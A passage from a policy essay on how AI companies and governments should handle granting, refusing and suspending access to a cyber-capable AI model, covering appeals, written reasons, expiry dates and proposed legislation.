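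The written reasons can be short. They might state that the company has confirmed who runs the project, has not yet checked how well the account is protected, and will end the access in 30 days. By the end of the week, the new reviewer also has several days of records showing how the maintainer used the model. The company can finish its ordinary two-week check well before day 30 and move an honest maintainer to regular access, so the expiry date should mostly affect accounts that nobody has checked properly.

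The refusal is harder to get right. Suppose nobody answers at the security address because the person who reads it is busy restoring a hospital's server. The company cannot confirm the request, so it refuses the applicant an account and explains what confirmation is missing. It scans the public code itself and sends the results to the project's listed contacts. On Thursday, two hospitals confirm that they have worked with the applicant for years, and a new reviewer grants limited access.

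Expiry does little for a refused applicant. An account closes when an admission lapses and reopens when a suspension lapses, but an applicant whose refusal lapses still has no access. A company could promise to admit anyone who has heard nothing after a week, but an attacker could then flood it with applications and wait. Passing every overdue case to a named senior manager and publishing how many there were would be safer. This would give the company a reason to answer, though a weaker one than automatic admission would.

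In the third column, the company has already given the maintainer access, and one night someone starts using the account to write exploits for a bank's software. The company suspends the account within minutes. It calls the number on the original application, because an intruder may be reading the maintainer's email. There may be an innocent explanation, such as an open-source component that the bank's software and the hospital program share. Meanwhile, the company can keep scanning the hospital program and send the results to a contact it has confirmed by phone, so that a mistaken suspension doesn't leave hospitals without help.

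Cutting off customers because of a policy change needs a different order of steps. Nobody suspects an intruder, so notice, the customer's response and the review can all come before access ends.

Officials could also have followed this timetable in June. The largest gain would have been written, unclassified reasons, which Anthropic would have had by Saturday, June 13. A second decision would have followed by June 19. Partial relief actually came on June 26 and full relief on June 30, so the timetable would have helped selected defenders about a week earlier if the reviewer had agreed to exempt them. The 30-day limit would have made no difference, since it would have ended the order only on July 12.

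### Leaks, overload and impostors

The reasons given for a decision can reveal a secret flaw. The rule on denial orders deals with a similar problem by requiring officials to word their reasons so that they protect national security, business secrets and investigations. For access decisions, the company can also send its reasons privately and publish a summary months later. An intruder who controls an account might still learn from the reasons which alert exposed them, so the company should send the reasons through a channel other than that account and leave out how it detected the activity.

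In rare cases even a vague reason reveals too much. If a company suddenly withdraws a model from every maker of one kind of hospital device, a capable attacker will know to look for a flaw in those devices. The company could give the full reasons only to a reviewer who can keep them secret. But the customer cannot rebut reasons it has not read, so the company should release them once a fix is out.

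Appeals could also overwhelm the reviewers. Suppose a programme refuses 200 applicants a month and half ask for a second review. At three hours each, the reviews take 300 hours a month, roughly the work of two full-time people, which a large AI company can afford. But if 120 requests arrive each month and the reviewers can finish only 100, 120 cases will be waiting after six months. A new request will then wait about five weeks, so the programme can't keep its promise to answer within a week.

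A company can limit this by allowing only one review of each refusal unless the applicant has new evidence, and by reviewing appeals from applicants under attack first. It should also look at why people appeal and how often they succeed. If reviewers overturn a third of the refusals, making first decisions more carefully would save more work than letting the queue grow. If they overturn almost none, the company might shorten the review, though a low rate could also mean that reviewers defer too much to the first decision.

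Attackers will try the fast route because it has the fewest checks. They can create the emergency themselves by attacking software that hospitals use, then writing to the AI company and claiming to maintain that software. An emergency should therefore speed up the answer without increasing access. If the company scans the software itself and sends the findings only to the project's long-established contact, an impostor gains nothing from the scan.

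Limiting access also lets the company accept a higher chance that an applicant is dangerous. In the earlier example, the harm from admitting a dangerous applicant was nine times the protection lost by refusing a legitimate one, so the company could admit only applicants with less than a one in ten chance of being dangerous. If limited access cuts the harm to twice that protection, the threshold rises to one in three. These ratios are invented, but they show why a rushed check that would be reckless for full access may be adequate for access limited to a single program. An intruder who already reads the project's email could defeat this arrangement, but would get the flaws of one program instead of a tool for finding flaws in thousands.

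### Putting the procedure into law

A company can adopt such a timetable in its contracts. A government needs legal authority to block a model, and the company and its customers need a way to make the government follow the procedure. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) accepted that government should be able to block unsafe models through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It argued that the June order did not meet this standard. Anthropic had an interest in making this complaint, but the order included no reasons or end date, which supports it.

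On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive set out a fuller plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). It proposed five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside AI companies, a limit on using AI to build better AI, and pacing the development of the strongest models. The plan would also let the government block releases and some internal work, subject to a "well-defined administrative process to avoid arbitrary, secretive judgement calls".

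Such a process would need details that Amodei's sentence omits, such as who decides, how soon, on what evidence and with what review. Even with those details, it would still require judgement. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, supports giving the government this power but thinks contested judgement calls are unavoidable because the science of assessing AI risk is still poor. That seems true of the June bypass, which the NSA and Anthropic judged very differently. A reviewer could not have settled the science in a week, but could have found out whether the two sides were describing the same technique.

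Amodei also wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help develop the next one. This need not delay defenders, because it restricts developers' own use of the model, not customers' access to it.

His position on liability might make admission harder. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI companies should remain responsible for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI legislation. There are good reasons for that rule, but it gives companies another motive to refuse doubtful applicants, since a refusal seldom leads to a claim. A duty to give reasons and a second review would slightly offset that motive. Courts could also treat a properly documented admission as evidence of reasonable care.

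President Trump's adviser David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to restrain. He argued that it imposes "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and would not work for the many small, customised models that businesses use (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

Sacks has a good point about audits and resident evaluators, which could cost a small developer a large share of its income. His objection is weaker against deadlines, written reasons and expiry dates for government orders, because the government does most of the work they require. A start-up probably needs these protections more than Anthropic does, since its founders are less likely to get a meeting with the Commerce Secretary.

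The objection regains some force if the law makes developers give their own applicants reasons and reviews. A company with ten employees and one good cyber model could not staff a review desk every weekend. Congress could apply those duties only to developers that handle many applications. Exempting small developers from all safety rules would be riskier. VandeHei and Allen note that AI safety advocates worry about small models that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards. But a developer that lets everyone download its model isn't choosing among applicants, so it has no access decisions to review.

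Another proposal, from Mayer Brown, would replace private letters with a published export category. Once BIS knows which technical features concern it, it could list them under 0Y521, a holding category on the US control list. All developers would then know which abilities trigger a licence requirement, and outsiders could check whether Commerce treated similar models alike. As with the NSA's tests, BIS would have to keep the exact thresholds secret and describe the abilities in general terms.

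BIS could not have written such a category on the afternoon of June 12. Just Security observes that Commerce's private letters are often followed by wider public restrictions. Commerce could combine the two by sending a letter in an emergency and having it lapse after 30 or 60 days unless BIS had published a rule or written new reasons by then. Just Security suggests that in the meantime Commerce could publish guidance on the kind of threat it sees and the steps that would resolve it.

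Congress has not yet settled these questions. VandeHei and Allen reported on December 2 that no new law had passed in the eleven weeks since Amodei's first essay on the subject. The Remote Access Security Act, the export-control bill that the House passed in January, would be a natural place to add a deadline for reviewing urgent orders.

The need for speed is no reason to leave out such a deadline. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes political institutions as very slow, but the denial-order rule gives a judge and an Under Secretary 15 working days in total, and in De Geetere's case they met that limit once the judge had the file. A bill could set the same deadlines for AI models, let affected customers appeal as well as the developer, and require the government to keep enough judges working during a government shutdown.
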